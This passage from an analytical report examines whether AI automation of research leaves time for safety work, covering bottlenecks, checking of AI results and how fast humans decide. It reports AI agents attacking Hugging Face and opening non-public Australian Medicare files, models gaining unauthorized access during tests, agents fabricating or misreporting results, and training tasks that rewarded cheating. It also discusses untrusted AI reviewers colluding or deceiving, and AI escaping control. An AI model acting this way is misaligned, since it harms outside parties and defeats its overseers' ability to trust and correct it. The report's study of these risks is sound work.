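| 50% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 370 | 68 |
| 99% | 100 | 130,000 | 101 |

If half the tasks are automated, a hundredfold AI workforce brings research close to its maximum speed-up, and adding more AI labor barely helps. If 90% are automated, the remaining human tasks hold research back much less, and more AI labor would help a good deal. Automating the next few tasks can therefore speed up research more than running ten times as many copies of the same system.

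The figure of 370 depends heavily on σ. It would be 100 if σ were 0.5, and Tadepalli considers values from 0 to 0.83. Nobody has measured substitution between the tasks of AI research. If the last 10% is work that nothing else can make up for, such as deciding whether a result is trustworthy, then the Amdahl figure of 10 is closer to the truth.

#### Two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration

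The ceiling rises as AI learns to do more tasks, so it might keep ahead of the research. Tadepalli works out when progress would go on speeding up with a fixed number of people and a fixed stock of chips. The obstacle is that ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last. He derives two conditions, and both have to hold:

- **Efficiency.** Each doubling of total past research has to at least double the work that the same chips can do on automated tasks.
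- **Capability.** Each doubling of total past research has to at least double the ceiling that the human tasks impose.

Greater efficiency alone is not enough because the tasks that still require people eventually limit progress. Greater capability alone is not enough because an AI system that learns new tasks doesn't create more automated researchers, so the same chips have to cover more work and each task gets less research effort. Greater efficiency acts like population growth because it lets those chips run more researchers.

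To check the conditions, Tadepalli compares past rates of progress. He estimates that AI efficiency has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year and research labor at leading companies by about 2.4. Expressed as continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, which makes the returns to efficiency

0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

The acceleration can sustain itself only if the ratio is above 1. At 1.07, each doubling of past research multiplies efficiency by about 2.1, barely enough to produce the next doubling. A ratio about 6% lower would not be enough. In Epoch AI's earlier work, the best data came from the chess program Stockfish and gave a ratio of 0.83, just below the threshold, though the uncertainty was large enough to allow a value above 1.

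To estimate the returns to capability, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, because nobody has a list of which research tasks AI can do. He assumes that longer tasks are harder and that AI can do every task up to a certain length. Using 96 tasks that METR had timed with skilled people, he estimates that each doubling of that length automates about 60% of the remaining human work. The length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more compute. From these figures, he calculates returns to capability of 3.45, which means each doubling of past research raises the ceiling 11-fold.

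At these rates, the limit set by human tasks could loosen quickly, even within crunch time. If people still had to do half of the work at the start, a year of software progress at the past pace would leave them with about 16%, and the ceiling on the speed-up would rise from 6 to about 117. But task length may be a poor guide to which tasks people will still have to do. A manager may need only an hour to judge whether a line of research is worth pursuing, and that judgment could stay with people long after AI can write software for weeks at a time.

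Since all these inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible values. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Only capability was sufficient in 37%, only efficiency in 7%, and neither in 7%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and on noisy past data. The more reliable finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the combinations. Better data on how fast AI is becoming more efficient would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than better data on all the other inputs combined. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten.

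*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also finds that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. In its simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other fields leads to explosive growth within six years. However, the model lets a richer economy pay for more research along the way. Six years is also far longer than Cotra's default window, so such an explosion could be too slow to affect how much safety research fits into that window.

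Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. The only compute in the model runs automated researchers. His 49% therefore applies to a case where experiments never delay research. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labor and experiments is well below 1, the acceleration could stop even when both of his conditions hold.

### Both limits at once

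A rough calculation can combine the two limits, although neither Tadepalli nor Whitfill and Wu make it. It uses the amounts of research in the last column of the previous table, which already account for human tasks, as *L* in the formula for labor and experimental compute. With compute fixed and equal weights on labor and compute, the pace of research would be as follows.

| Share of tasks automated | Labor after human limits | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
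|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 68 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| 99% | 101 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 10 |

When AI can do half of the tasks, the tasks left to people limit research to about twice its old pace in every column, so it hardly matters how well labor replaces compute. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, the speed-up ranges from 2x to more than 8x across the columns. Duplication would lower these figures, and more chips or a greater weight on labor would raise them.

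METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled fits every column in the first row, so it is little evidence of whether the ceiling is 2, 5 or 32, or whether one exists. If this calculation is roughly right, companies won't learn how tightly compute limits them until AI does most of the research, and by then crunch time may already have begun.

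## Can results be checked as fast as they are produced?

Deciding which results to trust may be one of the last research tasks that people can hand over to AI. A finding helps a project only once somebody can rely on it. A proof with a hidden error doesn't help, and neither does a safety method that works only in the experiment that produced it. Other researchers also lose time if they build on the mistake.

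Suppose a result takes nine days of human work to produce and one day to check. If AI produces results instantly and people still check every one, the same staff can turn out ten times as many reliable results. If checking takes five of the ten days, they can only double their output. This is Amdahl's law again, with checking as the part that AI doesn't speed up.

Skipping the checks is risky because errors accumulate. If each result has a 95% chance of being right, a conclusion that depends on ten of them has only about a 60% chance of being right.

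### From formal proofs to claims of safety

Some results are much easier to check than others. The table lists five kinds, roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Kind of result | How people can check it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A computer verifies every step | The formal statement may differ from the question people meant to ask |
| Code with tests | Run the tests and read the code | The tests cover only the cases somebody thought of |
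| Experiment with a clear score | Repeat it, preferably on new data | The score may not measure what matters |
| Conceptual argument | Experts read it and look for gaps | Experts disagree and may share a false assumption |
| Claim that an AI system is safe | Test the system and weigh all the other evidence | The system may behave differently where nobody has tested it |

A simple program can check a formal proof, so readers don't need to trust its author. Repeating an experiment also requires little trust, but it can take as much computing power as the original, so a shortage of computing power for experiments slows down checking too.

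Checking conceptual work is slow and unreliable even when people do it. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

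A claim that a powerful AI system is safe is even harder to check, because it concerns how the system will behave in situations that haven't happened yet. Tests can cover only some of those situations, and a capable system may recognize that it is being tested. If a failure could be irreversible, people also can't just deploy the system and see what happens.

### Code that fewer people read

Programmers have the most experience with AI output that is produced faster than it can be checked. When a developer proposes a change to shared code, a colleague usually reads it before it is merged. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, this human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and Claude now reviews every proposed change as well.

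Anthropic examined the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website and concluded that the AI reviewer would have caught about a third of them. That would be a real improvement, since the checks in place at the time had missed all of these bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed about two-thirds. The figure is Anthropic's own and doesn't measure how many false alarms the reviewer raises.

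*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer had 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

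The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that got an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Together, these figures imply that the number of changes with a human reviewer's comment grew by about two-thirds, while the number without one quadrupled. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

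The extra code did no obvious damage. Developers merged 85% of pull requests at the end, compared with 91% before, and they did not have to undo a larger share of them. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, a stable merge rate is weak evidence of quality once reviewers approve most changes without comment, and neither measure would reveal security holes or code that will be hard to maintain.

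The study's evidence that AI increased output is stronger than its evidence about quality. It compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI, adjusting for changes among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. The researchers' preferred estimate is that AI increased each developer's output by about 50%, and the rest of the doubling reflects company-wide trends. Even that estimate is uncertain, because developers chose when to adopt AI. The review figures are company-wide trends, so they can't prove that AI caused the shift. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit developers' spending on it.

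Other data suggest that people review AI-assisted code less elsewhere too, though the pattern is uneven. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organizations, most of them AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for those that did was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI system received no explicit review before they were closed.

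#### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied what happens to the extra code, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They estimated the combined effect of adopting three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

| Stage of the work | Output after adopting all three |
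|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

They also looked at four large app marketplaces. Developers were publishing more new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four.

Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. As a check on the method, they ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. With this design, they can show that the gains shrink from one stage to the next, but not why. Slow human review could explain it, but each release may also contain more features now, or people may be using AI for projects they never meant to release. They could judge quality only indirectly,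 from how much people used the apps.

When they fitted a production model to these results, they got an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort at the next stage. Putting 0.25 into the formula for labor and compute, with equal weights, gives a ceiling of 1.26, so even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by at most about a quarter unless people put in more effort there or AI took over their part. The estimate comes from software, and nobody has shown that it holds for AI research. But 0.25 is far below the 0.83 to 1 that Davidson considers likely for labor and experimental compute, so checking could be the tighter limit.

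### Two research papers that failed review

Many tests of AI research ability use tasks that a computer can score. Kirgis and colleagues tested how AI agents handle open questions by giving them the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model's input data have changed in character. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers.

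The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with sensible ideas, much like the authors' own, but dropped them after weak tests on small, artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

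Each agent could also ask another AI agent to review its drafts, and in fifteen rounds this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but mixed them with so many minor complaints that the serious ones didn't stand out. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of rethinking the project. They also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

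The AI reviewer was still too lenient, mostly giving a "weak reject" to two papers that the experts rejected outright. The study doesn't show whether the reviewer can recognize good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, a bias they disclose. A second run of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so a quirk of one model is a less likely explanation. The study also shows how slow checking can be. Each review took an expert days, which is one reason the sample is so small.

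### The 722 mathematical manuscripts

Mathematics has an advantage over most other research because a computer can check a proof if somebody writes it in a formal language such as Lean. Until recently, writing proofs this way took people so long that mathematicians seldom did it for new results. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) presented the company's attempts at ten research problems and said that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to OpenAI, as reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, an AI model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 hours to formalize and verify it. So within a few months, AI can make a kind of result much easier to check.

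On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, most of them produced by an unreleased model. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of work by ChatGPT Pro. About 42% came with a complete Lean proof, so more than 200 need a human reader. At two weeks each, one expert would need more than eight years to check them.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day and revised 14 others. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two depended on. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said its own audit had found the problems. But Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says that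 outside experts detected the error behind the withdrawals.

Those 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but this isn't an error rate, because hardly anyone had had time to read the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious. He is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version. Several mathematicians also found the writing very hard to follow.

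After a computer verifies a proof, people still have to check that the formal statement is the one they care about. This can be a small job. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 199-page paper about the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced. The paper's formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the computer check. A mathematician can therefore read those nine lines instead of the whole paper. But when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in general matched the original problems.

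Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found a mismatch between the written Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean version. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem is true, but the computer verified a different proof from the one people have been studying.

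A formal proof doesn't show whether an idea is new. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gave a Lean proof for each of its ten results. Experts who read the results told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from other people's recent work without proper credit.

Later in October, OpenAI said its model had put Yang–Mills theory, a framework in physics, on a firm mathematical footing. OpenAI is holding back the 1,147-page proof until a committee of five physicists is convinced that it is right.

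### Cotra's dilemma

Companies that plan to use AI for safety research face a harder version of this problem, because the AI systems may themselves be untrustworthy. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra says that checking everything the systems do slows the work down, while letting them work unchecked is fast but gives them the power to take over. She considers it crucial to reach a point where people have good reason to rely on what the systems produce.

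In the earlier example, a result takes nine days to produce and one to check. Checking every result limits the speed-up to tenfold. Checking only one in ten would allow a 100-fold speed-up, but people would be accepting the other nine unchecked.

A software company can often accept unchecked work, because it can fix most bugs after users find them. In crunch time, the unchecked work might include the code that trains the next AI system and the tests meant to show that it is safe. A system with goals of its own could use that work to gain influence over its successor. Deliberate errors are also harder to find than honest mistakes, because an author who wants to mislead will try to make bad work look good.

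The evidence from software and research so far is mostly about honest mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make the final papers look better. Checking that works well enough today may therefore not be enough for AI systems that have a reason to deceive and can do it well.

The dilemma is mildest for results that are easy to check. A company can accept a formal proof from an AI system it doesn't trust at all, provided people have read the statement being proved. When an AI system argues that its successor is safe, people must either understand the argument well enough to judge it or trust the system that wrote it.

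### Possible ways out

**AI reviewers** are the obvious answer to a shortage of human reviewers, and companies already use them. They are fast and catch errors. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, subordinate agents made up or misreported results five times, and the agent in charge noticed every time.

Additional reviewers help more if they miss different errors. Suppose an AI system makes a serious error in one result out of ten, and a reviewer catches 90% of those errors. That leaves a serious error in one result out of 100. A second reviewer who catches 90% of the errors the first one missed reduces this to one in 1,000. But if the second reviewer is a copy of the first and misses the same errors, the figure stays at one in 100.

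An AI reviewer can share blind spots with the model whose work it checks. If that model has acquired goals that conflict with its developers' goals, the reviewer may have them too and deliberately let harmful work through. Reviewers from another developer would probably share fewer faults, but people would still need an independent way to find out how well they review.

Disagreement between AI systems doesn't settle much by itself either. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol about OpenAI's manuscripts, and its output described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". Either the model that wrote the manuscript or the one that judged it was wrong, and finding out which takes an expert or a formal proof.

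Formal proof largely avoids this problem, because the program that checks the steps is small, well understood and doesn't share the author's faults. Proofs can also cover some software, when people can state exactly what a program must do. But most AI research is experimental. Nobody has defined "this system will not harm people" precisely enough to prove it, and a proof about a simplified model of an AI system may not hold for the real one.

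**Sampling** means checking some of the work and judging the rest by it. If experts check 100 results at random and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all the results are wrong. That may be good enough for 10,000 routine results, even though up to about 300 could be wrong, but not for work where a single error could be disastrous. Sampling also doesn't help with errors that the experts can't recognize.

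People can also check the riskiest work instead of a random sample. Some software projects seem to do this already. Among projects that merge some changes without review, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that people skipped review for 69% of AI agents' changes to tests but only 25% of their bug fixes. This saves effort if people know where the risks are, but in a new field they may not. Skipping review of tests is also questionable when people rely on those tests to catch errors in everything else.

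Making research questions more testable would move work up the ranking. Researchers can sometimes replace a vague problem with one whose solutions can be scored, as Anthropic did in its experiment with weak supervisors. AI agents can then try thousands of approaches, and people need to check only the score and the winning method.

But someone has to check that a high score means what people want it to mean, which is conceptual work. Agents working toward a score may also find ways to raise it that don't solve the underlying problem. And if money and computing power go mainly to questions with scores, the rest of safety research could fall behind. A company can measure how often a model lies in the company's own tests, but it can't measure in advance how often a more capable model will lie when the stakes are real. People will therefore have to decide how much evidence from tests is enough.

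## Do human decisions speed up too?

Even when people trust a result, somebody has to decide what to do about it, such as release a model, stop a training run, warn a government or sign an agreement. If AI speeds up research but these decisions take as long as before, more research happens between one decision and the next.

To illustrate the problem, MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the events and inventions of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima about three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war in 1962, lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations,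 later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

If everything went ten times faster, the same events would happen in the same order, and only the dates would change. Kennedy would think and talk ten times faster too, so his 20 minutes would allow as much deliberation as 200 minutes did in 1962.

The danger comes from technology speeding up while people don't. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day. People would face as much new technology each year as they really did, with a tenth of the usual waking time to understand it, argue about it and respond.

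Institutions add their own delays. Politicians serve terms of several years, and faster thinking would not bring the next election forward. A company can take months to replace its chief executive.

### Response times in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 show how long people took to respond to unauthorized actions by AI agents. In the first, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that the attack peaked between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. One of OpenAI's internal monitors raised an alert on July 19, and on July 20, seven days after the peak ended, the company found that its own agents were behind the attack. OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals could have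 prompted a quicker response.

Disclosure took much longer in the second incident. On June 18 (June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days later.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces the case through emails and text messages the government released in November. OpenAI had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of past agent runs. So the company may have been unaware of it for up to 55 days, and then took at least 29 more to tell Australia.

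OpenAI's email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and the agency that runs the website didn't notice it for almost 36 hours, until a Friday afternoon. Staff began to verify the report on Monday, confirmed it on Tuesday, September 15, and took the website offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office heard about the breach on Saturday, September 19. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then complained publicly about OpenAI's delay but also wanted to know why the government's own systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

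For much of the delay, nobody had noticed the problem, so there was no decision to make. OpenAI learned of the Medicare incident only when it reviewed old records after the attack on Hugging Face. Better monitoring could have removed most of those 55 days. The following 29 days are better evidence about human decisions, since OpenAI knew what had happened and had to choose whom to tell and when. But these are only two cases, both unfamiliar to the people involved, so they don't show how long a practiced response would take.

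### Pauses in training

OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their own research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published the post on August 18.

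OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. The 11-day pause covered reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed on October 1 but did not announce this until October 23, so the delay was twice as long as the pause.

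In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), Anthropic disclosed its own pauses. After finding that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests, it stopped using its riskier training tasks on unreleased models for several weeks. In April, before it knew of those incidents, it had frozen all changes to its training tasks for about a month because too many tasks rewarded cheating or did not work properly.

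Engineering probably took up more of this time than deliberation, so AI could shorten future pauses. In September, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems and fixed the weaknesses they found. People still had to judge when the repairs were good enough to start again.

### Eighty-four days at ten times the pace

If AI did research at ten times human pace, it would do 70 days' worth in the seven days OpenAI took to identify its agents. In the 84 days before Australia heard about the Medicare files, it would do 840 days' worth, or 2.3 years, about the time between the opening of Los Alamos and the bombing of Hiroshima.

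| Delay in 2026 | Calendar time | Research at ten times human pace |
|---|---|---|
| From the end of the Hugging Face attack's peak until OpenAI identified its agents | 7 days | 70 days |
| From the Medicare access until OpenAI recorded it | Up to 55 days | Up to 1.5 years |
| From that record until OpenAI told Australia | At least 29 days | At least 9.5 months |
| From OpenAI's email until the Prime Minister's office heard | 9 days | 3 months |

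Research did not run at that pace in 2026. At the doubled pace METR estimated for Anthropic, 84 days would produce as much progress as five and a half months at the old pace. If a shortage of experimental compute limited the speed-up to a factor of 3.7, as in the calculation with Epoch's elasticity, 84 days would produce about ten months' worth.

The delay would matter even if research didn't speed up at all, because 84 days is nearly a quarter of a 12-month window. A government that learned of a dangerous system that late would have that much less time for every kind of response, including those that more research labor can't speed up.

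### Decisions that people can make in advance

Within weeks, OpenAI became much faster at warning governments. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). The week before, OpenAI had alerted the New South Wales government to another incident within 48 hours (The News International, *OpenAI admits 'not good enough' response to Australia government hacks*).

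If those 48 hours ran from when OpenAI discovered the incident, the comparable delay in the Medicare case was at least 29 days, so the company had become about 15 times faster. New monitoring helped, but part of the gain probably came from a policy change that meant staff no longer had to wait for a full investigation before telling anyone.

Release rules can save time in the same way. On August 7, OpenAI said it would slow the development of Astra, its next major model, until it had the right safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the company's Preparedness Framework, a set of safety rules first published in 2023, required this. OpenAI therefore didn't have to debate whether such a model called for a slowdown. It also saved time by acting on preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the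 most serious level of cyber capability, rather than waiting for proof.

The shortest deadline for a human decision in the new rules is 30 minutes. If OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Indecision therefore pauses the activity, whereas in the Medicare case it led to more waiting. An AI working at ten times human pace would do five hours' worth of human research in those 30 minutes.

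Rules written for today's pace of research may still be too slow. In September, the Australian officials handling the Medicare case read that OpenAI would disclose incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. If research moved ten times faster, those 12 business days, a little over two weeks, would be enough time for more than five months of research at today's pace.

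Companies and governments can also make decisions about spending and access early. A company can decide now how much computing power safety research will get once AI does most of the work. A government can set aside emergency money before it needs it, much as Operation Warp Speed paid for vaccine production before the trials were over. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that in 2025, British and American civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the most powerful AI models available to the public. Governments could change their security and purchasing rules, reach confidentiality agreements with AI companies and train their staff before a crisis.

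MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest agreeing in advance on a clear sign that an explosion in AI research has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. This could prevent a long argument about whether things have changed, but someone would have to measure the sign. METR needed 11 weeks to study how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated. At ten times human pace, more than two years' worth of research would happen in that time, so companies would have to measure the sign continuously and outsiders would have to be able to check it quickly.

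Decisions made in advance also miss cases that nobody foresaw. Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training and test run that used tools. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring, but it says this effort overlooked tests of its models, especially those run by outside organizations. Its July incidents happened in such tests.

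### Consent, law and negotiation

Other decisions are slow because other people must agree to them. Australia announced on November 10 that it would create an AI safety regulator in response to the Medicare breach (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026). The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, at least six months after the breach. In six months, AI working at ten times human pace would do research that would take humans five years.

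AI could draft such a law in far less time, but drafting is only part of lawmaking. Members of parliament have to debate the draft, and companies and citizens need a chance to object. These steps can reveal mistakes, and they give people who dislike the result a reason to accept it. A government could shorten them in an emergency, but the law would be somewhat worse and have less public consent.

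International agreements are even harder to speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse think new treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and that even superintelligent AI might not speed this up dramatically. They also argue that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to build it. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling all of them. Once one country has won, it no longer gains from such a deal. If the two countries wait for better AI negotiators, they could therefore lose the chance to reach an agreement.

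Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a letter on pacing AI development within hours of its publication. Endorsing it was the easy part of coordination, and at the end of August Anthropic was still calling for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" that would apply across the industry. To agree on one, companies would have to settle who slows down, by how much and who checks, and rivals have good reason to bargain over each point.

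### AI advisers and delegated decisions

Optimists reply that AI will speed up decisions as well as research. AI advisers could work around the clock, reading every incoming report, comparing the options and forecasting their consequences. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI delegates that negotiate for two rival governments with full access to their secrets, then forget everything except the agreed text. Each side could look for a good deal without revealing its weaknesses.

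There is some evidence for this from computer security. Hugging Face ended the July attack two days after detecting it, with help from an AI model that anyone can download and run, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. This doesn't show how long the response would have taken without AI.

In other cases, companies have delegated the decision itself to an automated system. Anthropic built a classifier to detect attempts to break out of a testing environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs and ends the task without waiting for a human decision, and it alerts a person.

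The decision to stop a task is probably the easiest to delegate, because people can usually restart the task after a false alarm. Decisions to release a powerful model or give it more access are harder to delegate, because a mistake may be irreversible. People who delegate them face Cotra's dilemma again, since they must either check the AI's work slowly or take the risk of trusting it.

Even when AI does much of the work, the remaining human decisions can pile up. Anthropic had automated the review of its training tasks, but a person still had to decide on each one the system flagged, which slowed the process. By spring 2026, the company was producing new tasks faster than it could vet them, which was one reason for the April freeze. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use and reinstated them only after repairs. Human reviewers had also sometimes dismissed flags as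 false alarms, leaving flawed tasks in training for too long.

Amdahl's law applies to decisions too. Suppose a decision takes ten days, of which people spend eight gathering and analyzing facts and two discussing what to do. If AI does the first part instantly, the decision takes two days and is five times faster. But if research has become ten times faster, researchers do as much in those two days as they used to do in 20, twice as much as they did during the original ten-day decision. To keep up, people would have to finish their discussion in one day.

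Leaders may also make poor use of AI advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that officials already choose human advisers partly for loyalty and shared ideology, and may ignore correct AI advice because they dislike it. An AI adviser designed to please its user could lead to faster but worse decisions. Leaders also need time to learn when to trust an AI adviser, and they may not have enough if they start during crunch time.

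### When research has to wait

The calculations for ten times human pace assume that research continues while people decide. If researchers need permission to continue, research can end up moving only as fast as people decide.

Suppose a project alternates between ten days of research and five days in which people review the results and approve the next step. Each cycle takes 15 days. If AI does the research in one day, the cycle takes six days, so the project goes 2.5 times as fast instead of ten. Even with instant research, it could go at most three times as fast. If research always had to wait for approval, an 84-day decision would pause it for 84 days, and AI working at ten times the speed could not do 2.3 years' worth of unsupervised research in the meantime.

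OpenAI's pauses show that a company can hold back some kinds of research more than others. The company says its stronger security requirements caused "delays to frontier research". In August, a significant number of training and testing jobs involving Astra were still waiting for safer computing environments. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to those environments, but safety researchers who need the newest models may still have to wait for them.

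A requirement to wait slows only those who obey it. If one company pauses for 11 days while a rival works at ten times human pace, the rival does research that would take humans 110 days. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that mandatory testing before release could slow the fastest period of AI progress, but they think it would probably need international agreement, because otherwise countries that ignored the rules would gain an advantage.

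Making such a requirement binding on everyone takes laws and negotiations, which are among the slowest decisions to make. A company can adopt a 30-minute rule for itself in the middle of a crisis, but a government that wanted the power to halt research during a 12-month window would need the law in force before the window opened, because passing it afterward could take six months.

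## Does AI labor add safety research before the deadline, or bring the deadline closer?

Automated researchers can do safety research, but they can also do capability research, which brings dangerous systems closer and leaves less time to prepare protections against them. Planners who count only the added safety research will overestimate what people can get done in crunch time.

A short calculation combines the two effects. Suppose AI would become too powerful to control after another *D* months of capability research at the pace people manage without AI. If AI multiplies that pace by *c*, the window lasts *D*/*c* months. If AI multiplies the pace of safety research by *s*, each month of the window holds as much safety research as people would do in *s* months. Therefore

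safety research in the window = (*D*/*c*) × *s* = *D* × *s*/*c*

The table sets *D* at 60, or five years of progress at the human pace. The results are calculated from made-up inputs and are not a published forecast.

| Case | *c* | *s* | Length of the window | Safety research, in months at the human pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | 1 | 1 | 60 months | 60 |
| AI speeds up both equally | 10 | 10 | 6 months | 60 |
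| AI speeds up safety research less | 10 | 3 | 6 months | 18 |
| Only people do safety research | 10 | 1 | 6 months | 6 |

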